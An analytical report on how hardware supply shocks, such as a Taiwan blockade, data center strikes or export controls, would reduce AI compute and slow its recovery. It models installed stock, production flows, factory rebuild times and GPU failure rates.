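# How hardware supply shocks would affect AI progress and race dynamics

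## What a hardware supply shock is and why AI is exposed to one

A hardware supply shock is a sudden fall in the number of AI chips that developers can obtain or use. A blockade or an earthquake that stopped Taiwan's chip factories would cause one. So would the destruction of several large data centers, or a law that barred a country's companies from foreign chips. Forecasters care about such events because AI progress has so far gone together with rapid growth in compute, the computing power that companies use to develop or run AI. If that growth stopped, progress would presumably slow, though how much would depend heavily on what was lost.

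Analysts count compute either in single arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as an equivalent number of some standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, compares chips by the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. By this measure, the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of them were already running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

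### What an accelerator consists of and who makes the parts

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, mainly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, so named because they were first made for computer graphics), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Buyers use "chip" to mean a package of several pieces of silicon. A photograph in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* shows an H100 with one large processor in the middle and six smaller memory components around it, although most versions ship with only five of the six switched on.

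The processor in the middle is the logic die, which does the calculating. A chip factory, or fab, prints many dies at once on a silicon disc called a wafer and then cuts them apart. The memory around it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory of phones and laptops. Stacking lets data reach the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory. In the dominant method, which its inventor TSMC calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. An accelerator maker with plenty of dies and memory therefore cannot finish any accelerators without CoWoS capacity.

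TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes chips to other firms' designs. Its share of all contract chipmaking revenue, including revenue from older and simpler chips, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung was second with 5.9%, according to TrendForce market research cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 90%. Bloomberg Economics gives a lower figure of 62%, based on 2024 production capacity, but it covers all advanced logic chips and all production in Taiwan. Intel and Samsung can also make advanced chips, and both had products from the newest, 2-nanometre generation on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report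 May 2026* (2026).

The most important figure for AI, TSMC's share of accelerator production, is higher than any of these. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that TSMC makes nearly all of the world's supply, including the chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The main exception is Huawei, a Chinese company that lost access to TSMC under American export controls (government rules restricting the sale of chips and chipmaking tools across borders) and now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Its Ascend chips made up about 6% of accelerators in 2025.

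Three companies make the memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) estimates that SK Hynix had 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so market shares can change quickly. Having three suppliers is safer than having one if a fire hits a single plant. But SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and Epoch AI describes all three makers as effectively sold out, so none has much spare output to cover for another.

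The AI industry's ability to adjust to a shortage depends on who else buys the scarce component. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Much of the remaining logic went into phones and personal computers. If a tenth of the world's advanced logic production disappeared, accelerator makers could probably outbid phone makers for what was left and lose little. They would have almost no other buyers to outbid if the same share of HBM production disappeared. Their room to adjust is also shrinking in logic, because the newest accelerators compete for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which CNAS reports have been running near or even above their planned capacity since late 2025.

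A stoppage would take some time to reach buyers. Epoch AI estimates that a fab produces the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If only the wafer lines stopped, dies already in the pipeline could keep deliveries going for nearly four months. If the packaging lines stopped as well, deliveries could continue for closer to two months.

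AI hardware also depends on Taiwanese firms other than TSMC. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system draws on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and AMD's competing Helios system relies on Taiwanese packaging and server firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. TSMC now makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona and plans five more fabs there, but Arizona wafers alone do not replace those other firms. The supply chain also depends on one Dutch company, ASML, which makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip features. Losing ASML would do damage more slowly, since existing fabs would keep producing for a while, but new ones would lack their most important tool.

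### Why labs want so much compute

Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the current best capability, use compute in three ways. Training produces a model. Experiments test research ideas, mostly at smaller scale, before a lab commits to an expensive training run. Inference runs finished models for users.

Most of what AI developers spend on computing for research and development goes to work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending at three companies with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. For OpenAI in 2024, the final runs came to 9.6% of about $5 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, they came to 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the remainder went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.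 These are shares of money, and the final runs' share of the actual arithmetic is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a big training run does. Three companies is a small sample, but they differ a good deal in size and business model, and the pattern holds for all of them.

Inference also takes up a large share of the total. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Press reports collected by Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 bill for developing models at $4.1 billion and imply that inference came to about $2.7 billion.

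Labs want more compute for training, experiments, and inference. Larger training runs have generally produced better models. More experiments let researchers find out sooner which ideas still work at scale. Inference earns the revenue that pays for everything else, and a lab without enough compute for it has to turn customers away. According to CNAS, a lab short of chips can tighten usage limits, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models, or serve a worse product. Anthropic had already tightened limits on its Claude models at peak hours in 2026.

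Demand for computing power has climbed steeply. OpenAI's data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because newer chips also do more work per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about seventeenfold. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing set out plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies with plans of this kind have built their research programmes and finances around chips that do not exist yet, so an interruption in deliveries would be a serious problem for them even if every chip they already have kept working.

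### Kinds of shock

A supply cut stops new chips from arriving, but the installed stock, meaning all working accelerators already in data centers, keeps running and stays roughly the same size. Labs can continue their current work, but they lose the growth they would have had. The stock has been growing so fast that most of the chips that would exist in two years have not yet left the factory, so the loss starts small and becomes very large.

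In a capacity loss, by contrast, something destroys or disconnects installed chips while factories keep producing new ones. War, fire, sabotage or a long power failure could cause this. The damage is immediate, and new deliveries then begin to replace the lost capacity.

In the remaining case, the chips exist and work, but a law or a contract keeps somebody from using them. China has the most experience of this. Epoch AI recounts that China was a major buyer of HBM in 2024, and that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December alone, just before new American controls effectively closed the market. World production did not fall, because American designers absorbed the supply. Similarly, in March 2026, doubts over the rules stalled Nvidia's sales of its H200 chip to China, and according to CNAS the company moved the TSMC capacity to chips for American customers.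 Loss of access therefore mainly transfers supply to other buyers, who benefit. The loss also tends to be partial. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

American labs have a milder version of the same exposure. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, some of which also develop competing models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by its rival xAI. If a provider runs short of chips, the effect on the lab depends on the terms of their contract.

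The effect of a supply shock depends heavily on which component is missing, what share of it, for how long, who is hit, and whether a war or a recession accompanies the shortage. Losing Taiwan's factories for a year would stop nearly all accelerator production outside China, while losing one of the smaller memory makers for as long would only reduce it. Customs records behind Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A cut in TSMC's output would therefore fall mostly on American companies, and Huawei's separate manufacturing chain might escape the direct effect.

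A war over Taiwan might reduce demand for compute as well as supply, so estimates of a shock should probably account for a recession as well as lost factory output. Bloomberg Economics modelled both a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a war that drew in the United States. Under the blockade, output of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%. In the war, it falls by 75% outside China, because damaged shipping and new export bans make the chip shortage worse. The war also leaves world GDP 9.6% lower after a year and shrinks the economy of South Korea, home to two of the three memory makers, by 23%. In such a war, the labs would lose chips and memory together, and quite possibly investors and paying customers too.

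### Two examples with numbers

Two hypothetical cases make the consequences easier to calculate. In the two-year cut-off, a stock of 100 units that had been tripling every year receives no new chips for 24 months, then deliveries resume at the pre-shock rate. In the ten-percent loss, a disaster destroys 10 of the 100 installed units, and production continues as before.

Both are illustrations, not forecasts. They leave out war and recession to isolate the effect of the missing chips. Two years is longer than the one year Bloomberg Economics assumes for its war, but an interruption of that length is plausible if fighting destroyed existing fabs, because new ones take years to build. If the full stock is the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, one unit is 160,000 H100-equivalents and the ten-percent loss is 1.6 million, a little less than OpenAI was using at that date. Anthropic's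 largest campus, in Indiana, held around 500,000, so a disaster would have to destroy more than three sites of that size to cause such a loss.

Tripling is an assumption, but it is close to recent growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and that the capacity installed that year was 2.7 times the previous year's. It later found a slightly lower rate, with the capacity added each quarter growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that pace, growth of the whole stock will gradually fall towards the same rate. The assumption is therefore slightly high, and it makes the loss from the two-year cut-off look somewhat larger than it would be if growth were already slowing.

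### Why the evidence is partial

Nobody has observed a full-scale shock to AI chips, and the closest events each resemble only part of one. The 2021 chip shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion, CNAS notes, as nearly finished cars sat in factory lots because they lacked parts worth a few dollars. This is good evidence that a small missing component can stop a large industry. But carmakers caused some of the shortage themselves by cancelling orders early in the pandemic, and they need new chips for every car they make, whereas an AI lab can keep using the chips it already has. China's experience under export controls concerns AI directly, but it involves only one country, which could fall back on smuggling and domestic production while the rest of the world kept buying chips.

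Economic models can describe a larger event, but they rely on strong assumptions. Bloomberg Economics assumes that output in every industry that uses chips falls in step with the supply of chips, and acknowledges that stockpiles could reduce the losses or irreplaceable parts could increase them. It also reports its results in GDP, which says little about how fast AI models improve. The number of chips already in operation is uncertain too. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation. If they take two quarters, the figure is about 12 million, and every estimate based on the installed stock changes as well.

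## How much computing power would remain and how long recovery would take

The compute left after a shock depends on how much was installed when the shock hit and how much new chips from factories would have added afterwards. No company or government publishes global figures for either, so analysts estimate them from company accounts.

### Counting the stock and the flow

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by breaking down each quarter's revenue by chip model, based mostly on what the company tells investors, and then using reported prices to convert revenue into chip counts. Nvidia has also disclosed some shipment totals for its Hopper and Blackwell generations, which help check the estimates. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the weakest. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend from the central figure by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

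That is a wide range, but most of the uncertainty cancels out when estimating the share of expected compute that a shock would remove. If Epoch AI has undercounted every quarter by a third, the stock and the flow are both larger by the same proportion, so the share is unchanged. An error in the growth rate would distort the share much more.

The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were roughly three times the total a year earlier, so about 13 million must have been sold in 2025 alone. Older chips make up very little of the total. In the last quarter of 2023, Nvidia and Google together added about 540,000 H100-equivalents, according to the quarterly table that Epoch AI published in January 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million by itself, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Because older chips make up so little of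 the total, Epoch AI can ignore retired chips, but the failure rate would matter a good deal once replacements stopped.

The assumed tripling lies between Epoch AI's January estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 and a later estimate of 2.5 times a year for deliveries, by Juniewicz and You (2026) in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At the later rate, deliveries would grow from 13 million in 2025 to about 33 million in 2026, and the total would rise 2.7 times. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found almost the same growth in compute capacity, 2.6 times in a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If deliveries grow 2.5 times a year, a stock of 100 units would reach about 680 after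 two years, compared with 900 if the stock tripled each year.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The US share of the stock is also growing. The United States accounted for 78% of the compute that buyers acquired in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it depends more on weaker chips.

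### The two-year cut-off

A stock that starts at 100 units and triples every year follows 100 × 3^t, where t is in years. It initially grows by 100 × ln 3, or about 110 units a year, which is about 9 units a month.

Without a shock, the stock would reach 300 units after one year and 900 after two. With no deliveries, it stays near 100, which is a ninth of the trend after two years. Of the 800 missing units, 200 would have arrived in the first year and 600 in the second. Because most of the loss comes late, it is proportionally smaller over the whole period than at the end. Over the two years, developers would have had about 730 unit-years of compute (a unit-year is one unit running for one year), but they get 200, or 27%.

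Recovery after that depends on whether production grows once factories restart. If they restart at 9 units a month and never expand, the stock takes more than seven more years to reach 900. If production instead grows from that level as it did before, the stock reaches 900 two years later than it otherwise would have, and it stays two years behind the old trend until it grows faster than before.

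The trend is a guess about how computing power would grow without the shock. Nine hundred units would be about 144 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that. This spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. If the boom was about to slow anyway, the loss from a cut-off would be smaller than the example suggests.

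Counting in H100-equivalents can also understate the loss from a cut-off. The unit measures raw arithmetic, but newer chips have improved faster at running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to Li, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6 times. If a cut-off had frozen the stock of chips for that year, developers would have ended it with 38% of the arithmetic capacity they would otherwise have had, but only 22% of the capacity to run agents.

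### The ten-percent loss

If a disaster destroys 10 of the 100 units and production continues, a stock that was tripling each year will be 100 × 3^t − 10 after t years. It returns to 100 when 3^t = 1.1, so t = ln 1.1 / ln 3 = 0.087 years, or about 32 days. If the stock was growing 2.5 times a year instead, recovery would take 38 days.

The stock stays ten units below the trend permanently, but that gap soon stops mattering as the stock grows. On the day of the disaster, the stock falls to its level of 35 days earlier. It is 11 days behind the trend after one year and about 4 days behind after two.

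| Months after the shock | Trend | Cut-off, then growth resumes | Cut-off, then flat deliveries | Ten-percent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 12 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 290 |
| 24 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 890 |
| 36 | 2,700 | 300 | 210 | 2,690 |

Lost production therefore matters far more than lost machines, as long as the stock is growing this fast. Even if a disaster destroyed every installed accelerator in the world but spared the factories and the places to put new chips, the stock would be back at 100 in under eight months, since 3^t = 2 at t = 0.63 years. But in a mature industry where the stock grew by 10% a year, replacing a tenth of it would take a full year.

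### When one lab loses its main site

The 32-day figure is for the world as a whole, and replacement chips go to whoever ordered them, which may not be the company that lost its data center. At the end of 2025, xAI had around 550,000 H100-equivalents in two Memphis data centers, out of perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 in total. Losing both would have removed about 3.4% of the world's running compute, which new production would have replaced in 11 days. xAI, however, would have lost some 80 to 90% of its compute. If its deliveries had continued at a pace that would have tripled its compute in a year, it would have needed six or seven months to recover, as well as another building with enough power and cooling. Renting could shorten that, but only if another company had chips to spare. Anthropic now rents capacity at both sites, so the same loss today would affect two labs.

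This exposure persists as the industry grows. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site to 300,000 at Anthropic and Amazon's Indiana campus by June 2025. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, slightly faster than the world stock. Large training runs also need many chips with fast connections between them, so an equal number of replacements scattered across several cities may not do the same job.

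### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

Drone strikes on Amazon's cloud data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 are the closest thing to an observed loss of computing capacity. Amazon reported that drones directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third facility, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage in some places.

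Amazon groups its data centers into zones and designs many services to survive the loss of one. In the Emirates it lost the use of two of its three zones, so the usual backup arrangements were not enough. It advised customers to restore their data elsewhere and move their work to regions outside the Gulf, and it warned that recovery would be slow because the damage was physical. The outage lasted at least weeks, compared with hours for an ordinary cloud failure.

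The strikes probably had a tiny effect on AI compute. Amazon does not appear to have said how many accelerators it lost, and the visible disruption was to ordinary services such as banking and payments. Countries other than the United States and China have received only about 18% of the compute produced since 2022, and the Gulf has part of that. If the strikes had destroyed 50,000 H100-equivalents, a number chosen only for illustration, factories would have replaced them in about a day at the rate global compute was growing at the end of 2025.

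The strikes are better evidence about repair and relocation. Customers could move their workloads because Amazon had spare ordinary servers in other regions, but a company that lost a tenth of the world's accelerators would have much more trouble finding that many idle ones.

### How long a factory takes to repair or replace

The length of a supply cut depends heavily on whether the fabs' clean rooms (the sealed halls with filtered air where the machines work) survive. After a magnitude 7 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC reported that more than 70% of its tools were working again within ten hours. Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips, had a clean-room fire in March 2021. It restarted production after about a month and took roughly three months to return to full output. If a blockade left Taiwan's fabs intact, restarting them might take a similar time, but no one has restarted a whole country's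 chip industry after a long period without chemicals, gases or reliable power.

If the buildings are destroyed, a new fab would probably take two to four years, though it could take longer. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took under three years, but it makes older and simpler chips. TSMC blamed part of the delay in Arizona on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. After a war over Taiwan, those technicians might be unable to travel.

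Replacing the tools could take longer than replacing the buildings. ASML shipped only 44 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in 2024, and TSMC probably has well over a hundred. Replacing them all would take several years at ASML's 2024 pace, even if every new machine went to TSMC.

Memory fabs are no faster to build. Micron began building one in Idaho in 2023 and expects its first wafers in 2027. Packaging can expand more quickly, and TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. But Epoch AI points out that accelerator production grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and it thinks memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. Repairing the logic fabs first would do little to restore accelerator production if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the missing part.

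Twenty-four months is therefore rather long for damage that engineers can repair and rather short for the loss of the fabs themselves.

### What Arizona, Samsung and Intel could supply

Arizona could produce a surprisingly large number of logic dies. TSMC planned its first fab there for about 20,000 wafers a month, and each wafer holds around 60 dies the size of an H100's. If three quarters of the dies work, which is an assumption, and the fab makes nothing else, it would produce about 900,000 working dies a month, or 11 million a year. The whole world bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that accelerators use only a small part of the world's advanced logic.

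A logic die must be packaged before it can serve as an accelerator, and 何 notes that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, including those whose dies come from Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant near the Arizona fab but does not expect production before 2028. In a blockade, Arizona's dies would pile up unpackaged. The Arizona fab also has other customers, including Apple, and its 4-nanometre process is a generation too old for the newest accelerators.

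Samsung and Intel would probably need a year or more to start making Nvidia's and Google's AI chips in volume. Nvidia and Google designed the chips for TSMC's process, so engineers would have to redo the physical layout for another company's process, make test chips and fix the faults. There might still be enough machines to print the dies. Bloomberg Economics estimates that 38% of advanced logic capacity is outside Taiwan, about three times the share that AI accelerators used in 2025, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of "advanced" and AI's share has probably risen since.

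Packaging may be Intel and Samsung's more useful contribution. Intel runs advanced packaging plants outside Taiwan. Samsung makes logic and HBM and can package them together, so in principle it could build an entire accelerator by itself, but a war over Taiwan might also disrupt its South Korean factories.

If these substitutes deliver nothing in the first year of the cut-off and, rather optimistically, half the pre-shock flow in the second, they add 55 units. That brings the stock to 155, compared with 900 on the trend. The added chips would matter a great deal to the labs that got them, but the total would still be far below the trend because output was growing very fast before the shock, and the substitutes restore only half of its old level.

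### Inventories and chips in transit

Some chips would still be coming into use after the factories stopped. Of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million were probably not yet running. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and it later cut this to weeks. If 16 million were running and count as 100 units, 4 million awaiting installation would add another 25.

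Accelerators still in production would add to that. If wafer and packaging lines stopped together, the eight weeks of deliveries left would add about 23 units at the pre-shock growth rate. If only the wafer lines stopped, the sixteen weeks left would add about 50, provided there was enough memory to go with the dies. The running stock could therefore climb from 100 to between about 150 and 175 before levelling off, and users might hardly notice a shortage for the first few months.

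Chips already in the pipeline when the fabs stop would do little to shorten the gap in deliveries, because the pipeline would take sixteen weeks to refill after the fabs restart. Two years without wafers would mean about two years without deliveries, starting and ending a few months later. Construction crews could use that time to finish buildings and power connections, so the first new chips might go into service quickly.

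## How fast installed chips would fail without replacements

We have so far assumed that all 100 installed units keep working through the two-year cut-off. Some would break, and without deliveries nobody could replace them. Estimates of how many would break vary widely, partly because people use "failure" to mean different events.

Only permanent failures, after which a chip never works again, count as attrition and shrink the stock during a cut-off. An interruption stops a job, but the chip often works again after a restart or a repair. Owners retire working chips when newer ones do more with the same electricity, but this would mostly stop during a cut-off because they would have no newer chips to install.

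### Interruptions in Meta's training runs

The failure rate that people quote most often, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Large training runs stop this easily because all the chips work in step, so one fault can force the whole job to restart from its last saved copy. Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory (HBM). That makes 220 faults, equal to 1.34% of the chips in 54 days, or 9.1% over a full year. (The paper's table gives the 148 faults as 30.1% of the total, when they are really 35%. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the misprint. If the count is wrong instead, the yearly rate is about 8%.)

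The 9% figure is probably much too pessimistic because it counts every fault as a dead chip. A reset clears many GPU errors, and one bad machine can cause several interruptions before anyone removes it. In a later Meta training job, just seven servers caused 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers. The Llama 3 paper doesn't report how many GPUs Meta scrapped. On the other hand, 54 days is too short to show how chips wear in their third or fourth year.

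That later job ran on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about 10 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. GPU computing faults and HBM faults caused 30% of these interruptions, so the method that gives 9% for Llama 3 gives only about 3% here.

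Part of that improvement may be misleading. Salpekar and colleagues credit both earlier fixes for specific faults and the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation prevents further interruptions by taking suspect chips out of service, and during a cut-off the operator would have no replacements for them.

### Studies of smaller clusters

The number of chips that operators replaced is a better measure of attrition. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke et al., 2025) studied Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois with 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) and 608 H100s. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, but the operators replaced only four of the chips. They also replaced two H100s in 146 days. These figures imply yearly attrition of about 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s.

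Two replacements in 146 days is so small a count that it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's GPUs were also under less strain than a frontier lab's would be. They were busy only 41% to 51% of the time, and liquid cooling kept their average temperature at or below 40°C. Cui and colleagues also left out the testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and the operators replaced faulty hardware. In a stock that triples every year, two thirds of the chips are less than a year old, and some would still be in that early, error-prone period when a cut-off began.

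Other operators have published counts of failures, which are harder to interpret. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 2–5% of servers having a hardware failure each month, from IBM's account of its own clusters, *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). Over a year, that is 24 to 60 failures per 100 servers. If each failure destroyed one GPU in a server of eight, 3% to 7.5% of GPUs would be lost each year. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, which would be a loss of 22% a year if each failure destroyed a GPU. The true rates are probably lower, since many hardware failures involve other parts and technicians can fix some of the rest.

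### Titan's seven years

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for almost seven years. Some of its problems had little to do with the silicon. Oak Ridge Today reported that, early on, solder was cracking on the connectors between processors because the connectors contained too much gold. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of rework, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards.

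Titan's worst trouble began in 2015, when GPU failures rose sharply. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the laboratory had replaced about 8,500 GPUs, or 45% of the total, by early 2017. It could not replace the rest because Nvidia no longer made the part, so Titan's operators faced a small supply cut. They used the available replacements for the GPUs that Nvidia thought most likely to fail, and from July 2017 their scheduling software took the GPUs' age into account when placing large jobs.

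The 45% includes many GPUs that the laboratory replaced before they broke, so it is not a failure rate. But it shows that a defect can affect a large part of a fleet at once and take years to appear. If half the world's chips came from a generation with a similar defect, and every suspect chip eventually died, about 22 of the 100 units would be lost. A study lasting two and a half years, like Delta's, could easily miss such a defect.

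Ostrouchov and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation on Titan and found that survival depended strongly on cooling. Each Titan cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. Goedecke, reading the survival curves for the bottom cage in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reports that more than 95% of its GPUs lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% were still working in the coolest positions and a little over 60% in the warmest. Those figures imply attrition of at most 1.7% a year in the coolest positions and about 8% in the warmest, for the same model of chip. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, also finds worse survival in the top cage, both for memory errors and for the loss of a GPU's connection to its server, the two errors that led to replacement on Titan.

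Titan's chips were older and drew less power than today's accelerators, so these rates may not carry over exactly, though the effect of heat probably does.

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

People debating whether the AI boom can last often cite a much shorter lifespan. Goedecke traces it to a Tom's Hardware article that quoted an anonymous investor's social media post, which quoted an anonymous AI architect at Google. The architect guessed that a heavily used GPU would last "three years at most". Goedecke suspects the remark came from a paid interview service for investors, where experts have a reason to sound confident. People who later repeated the estimate shortened it to one or two years.

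Old chips still in service are evidence against the three-year claim. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that the company had never retired an A100 server, although Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020. Both companies benefit if investors believe chips last, and neither statement gives the share of the original chips that survived. Amazon could have kept every server and still replaced many of the GPUs inside. But the statements agree with the data from Titan and Delta, and the three-year claim rests on one unnamed person's guess.

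Investors also disagree about depreciation, the rate at which companies write off the cost of their chips. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Ma (2025) reports in *What happens to old AI chips?* that the research firm Alpine Macro replied that old chips remain useful for inference. Both sides are mainly arguing about what old chips are worth once better ones exist. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, which takes the sceptical side, argues that an old chip becomes uneconomical when a newer one earns far more from the same power supply. That argument would be much weaker in a cut-off, when there are no newer chips to buy and scarcity pushes up the rental price of old ones.

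Retirement dates are therefore a poor guide to how long chips can physically last. Epoch AI found that recent AI chip designs had a median of 3.9 years between their release and their last known use in training a frontier model. Labs moved on because better chips had arrived. Titan was also shut down to make room for a successor, in its seventh year, according to *Farewell Titan* (2019) by OLCF, the centre that ran it.

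### The two-year cut-off with attrition

If a fixed share *a* of the working chips fails each year, a stock of 100 units falls to 100 × (1 − *a*)^t after t years. The table shows the remaining stock for three failure rates. It includes a four-year cut-off because replacing destroyed factories could take that long.

| Yearly attrition | After 12 months | After 24 months | Unit-years of compute over 24 months | After 48 months |
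|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 3% | 97 | 94 | 194 | 89 |
| 9% | 91 | 83 | 182 | 69 |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 161 | 41 |

A loss of 3% a year fits the field data best, and the true rate could well be lower. At Delta's rates, 98 or 99 units would be left after two years. Nine percent is a cautious assumption, close to the rate in the warmest positions of Titan's bottom cage. A loss of 20% a year would probably require a widespread defect, poor cooling, or a shortage of other parts that made working GPUs unusable.

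Even 20% annual attrition would add little to the gap between the stock and its old trend. After two years, missing deliveries alone would leave the stock 800 units short, and attrition would add only 36 more. But losing a third of their compute would be serious for labs during the cut-off, because they would have to shrink their work each year as well as give up growth. If deliveries then resumed at the pre-shock rate and kept growing, the stock would return to 100 in about three weeks at 3% attrition, under two months at 9%, and three to four months at 20%.

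If the three-year claim were literally true and every chip failed at exactly three years old, the losses would be similar after two years but much worse after three. Because the stock was tripling, only a third of it was more than a year old when deliveries stopped, so 67 units would still be running after 24 months. All of those would fail during the third year. If chips do wear out at a certain age, most of a stock this young would keep running for a long time, then fail within a year or so.

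### What operators could do to keep chips running

Cooler chips should last longer, judging by Titan, and operators can cool them better or run them at lower power. Lower power also slows the chips, so it helps only if the work gained from longer-lasting chips exceeds the work lost to slower speed. If lower power cut attrition from 9% to 3%, the installed stock would deliver 194 unit-years over two years instead of 182. That is a gain of about 6%, so total output would rise only if the chips slowed by less than that. Speed usually falls by a smaller proportion than power, so a modest power reduction might be worthwhile. A lab that expected a four-year cut-off would have more reason to try it than one expecting deliveries within months.

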